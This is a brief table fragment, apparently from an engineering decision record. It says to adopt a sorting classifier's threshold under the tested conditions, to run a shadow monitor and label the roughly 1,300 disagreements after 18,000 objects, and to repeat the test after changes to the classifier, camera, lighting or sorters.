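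| Decision | Use the threshold for now, in the tested conditions only. Run the monitor alongside it without acting on its verdicts, and compare them again after 18,000 objects. Only the 1,300 or so on which they disagree need labels |
| Repeat the test | After any change to the classifier, camera, lighting or number of sorters |
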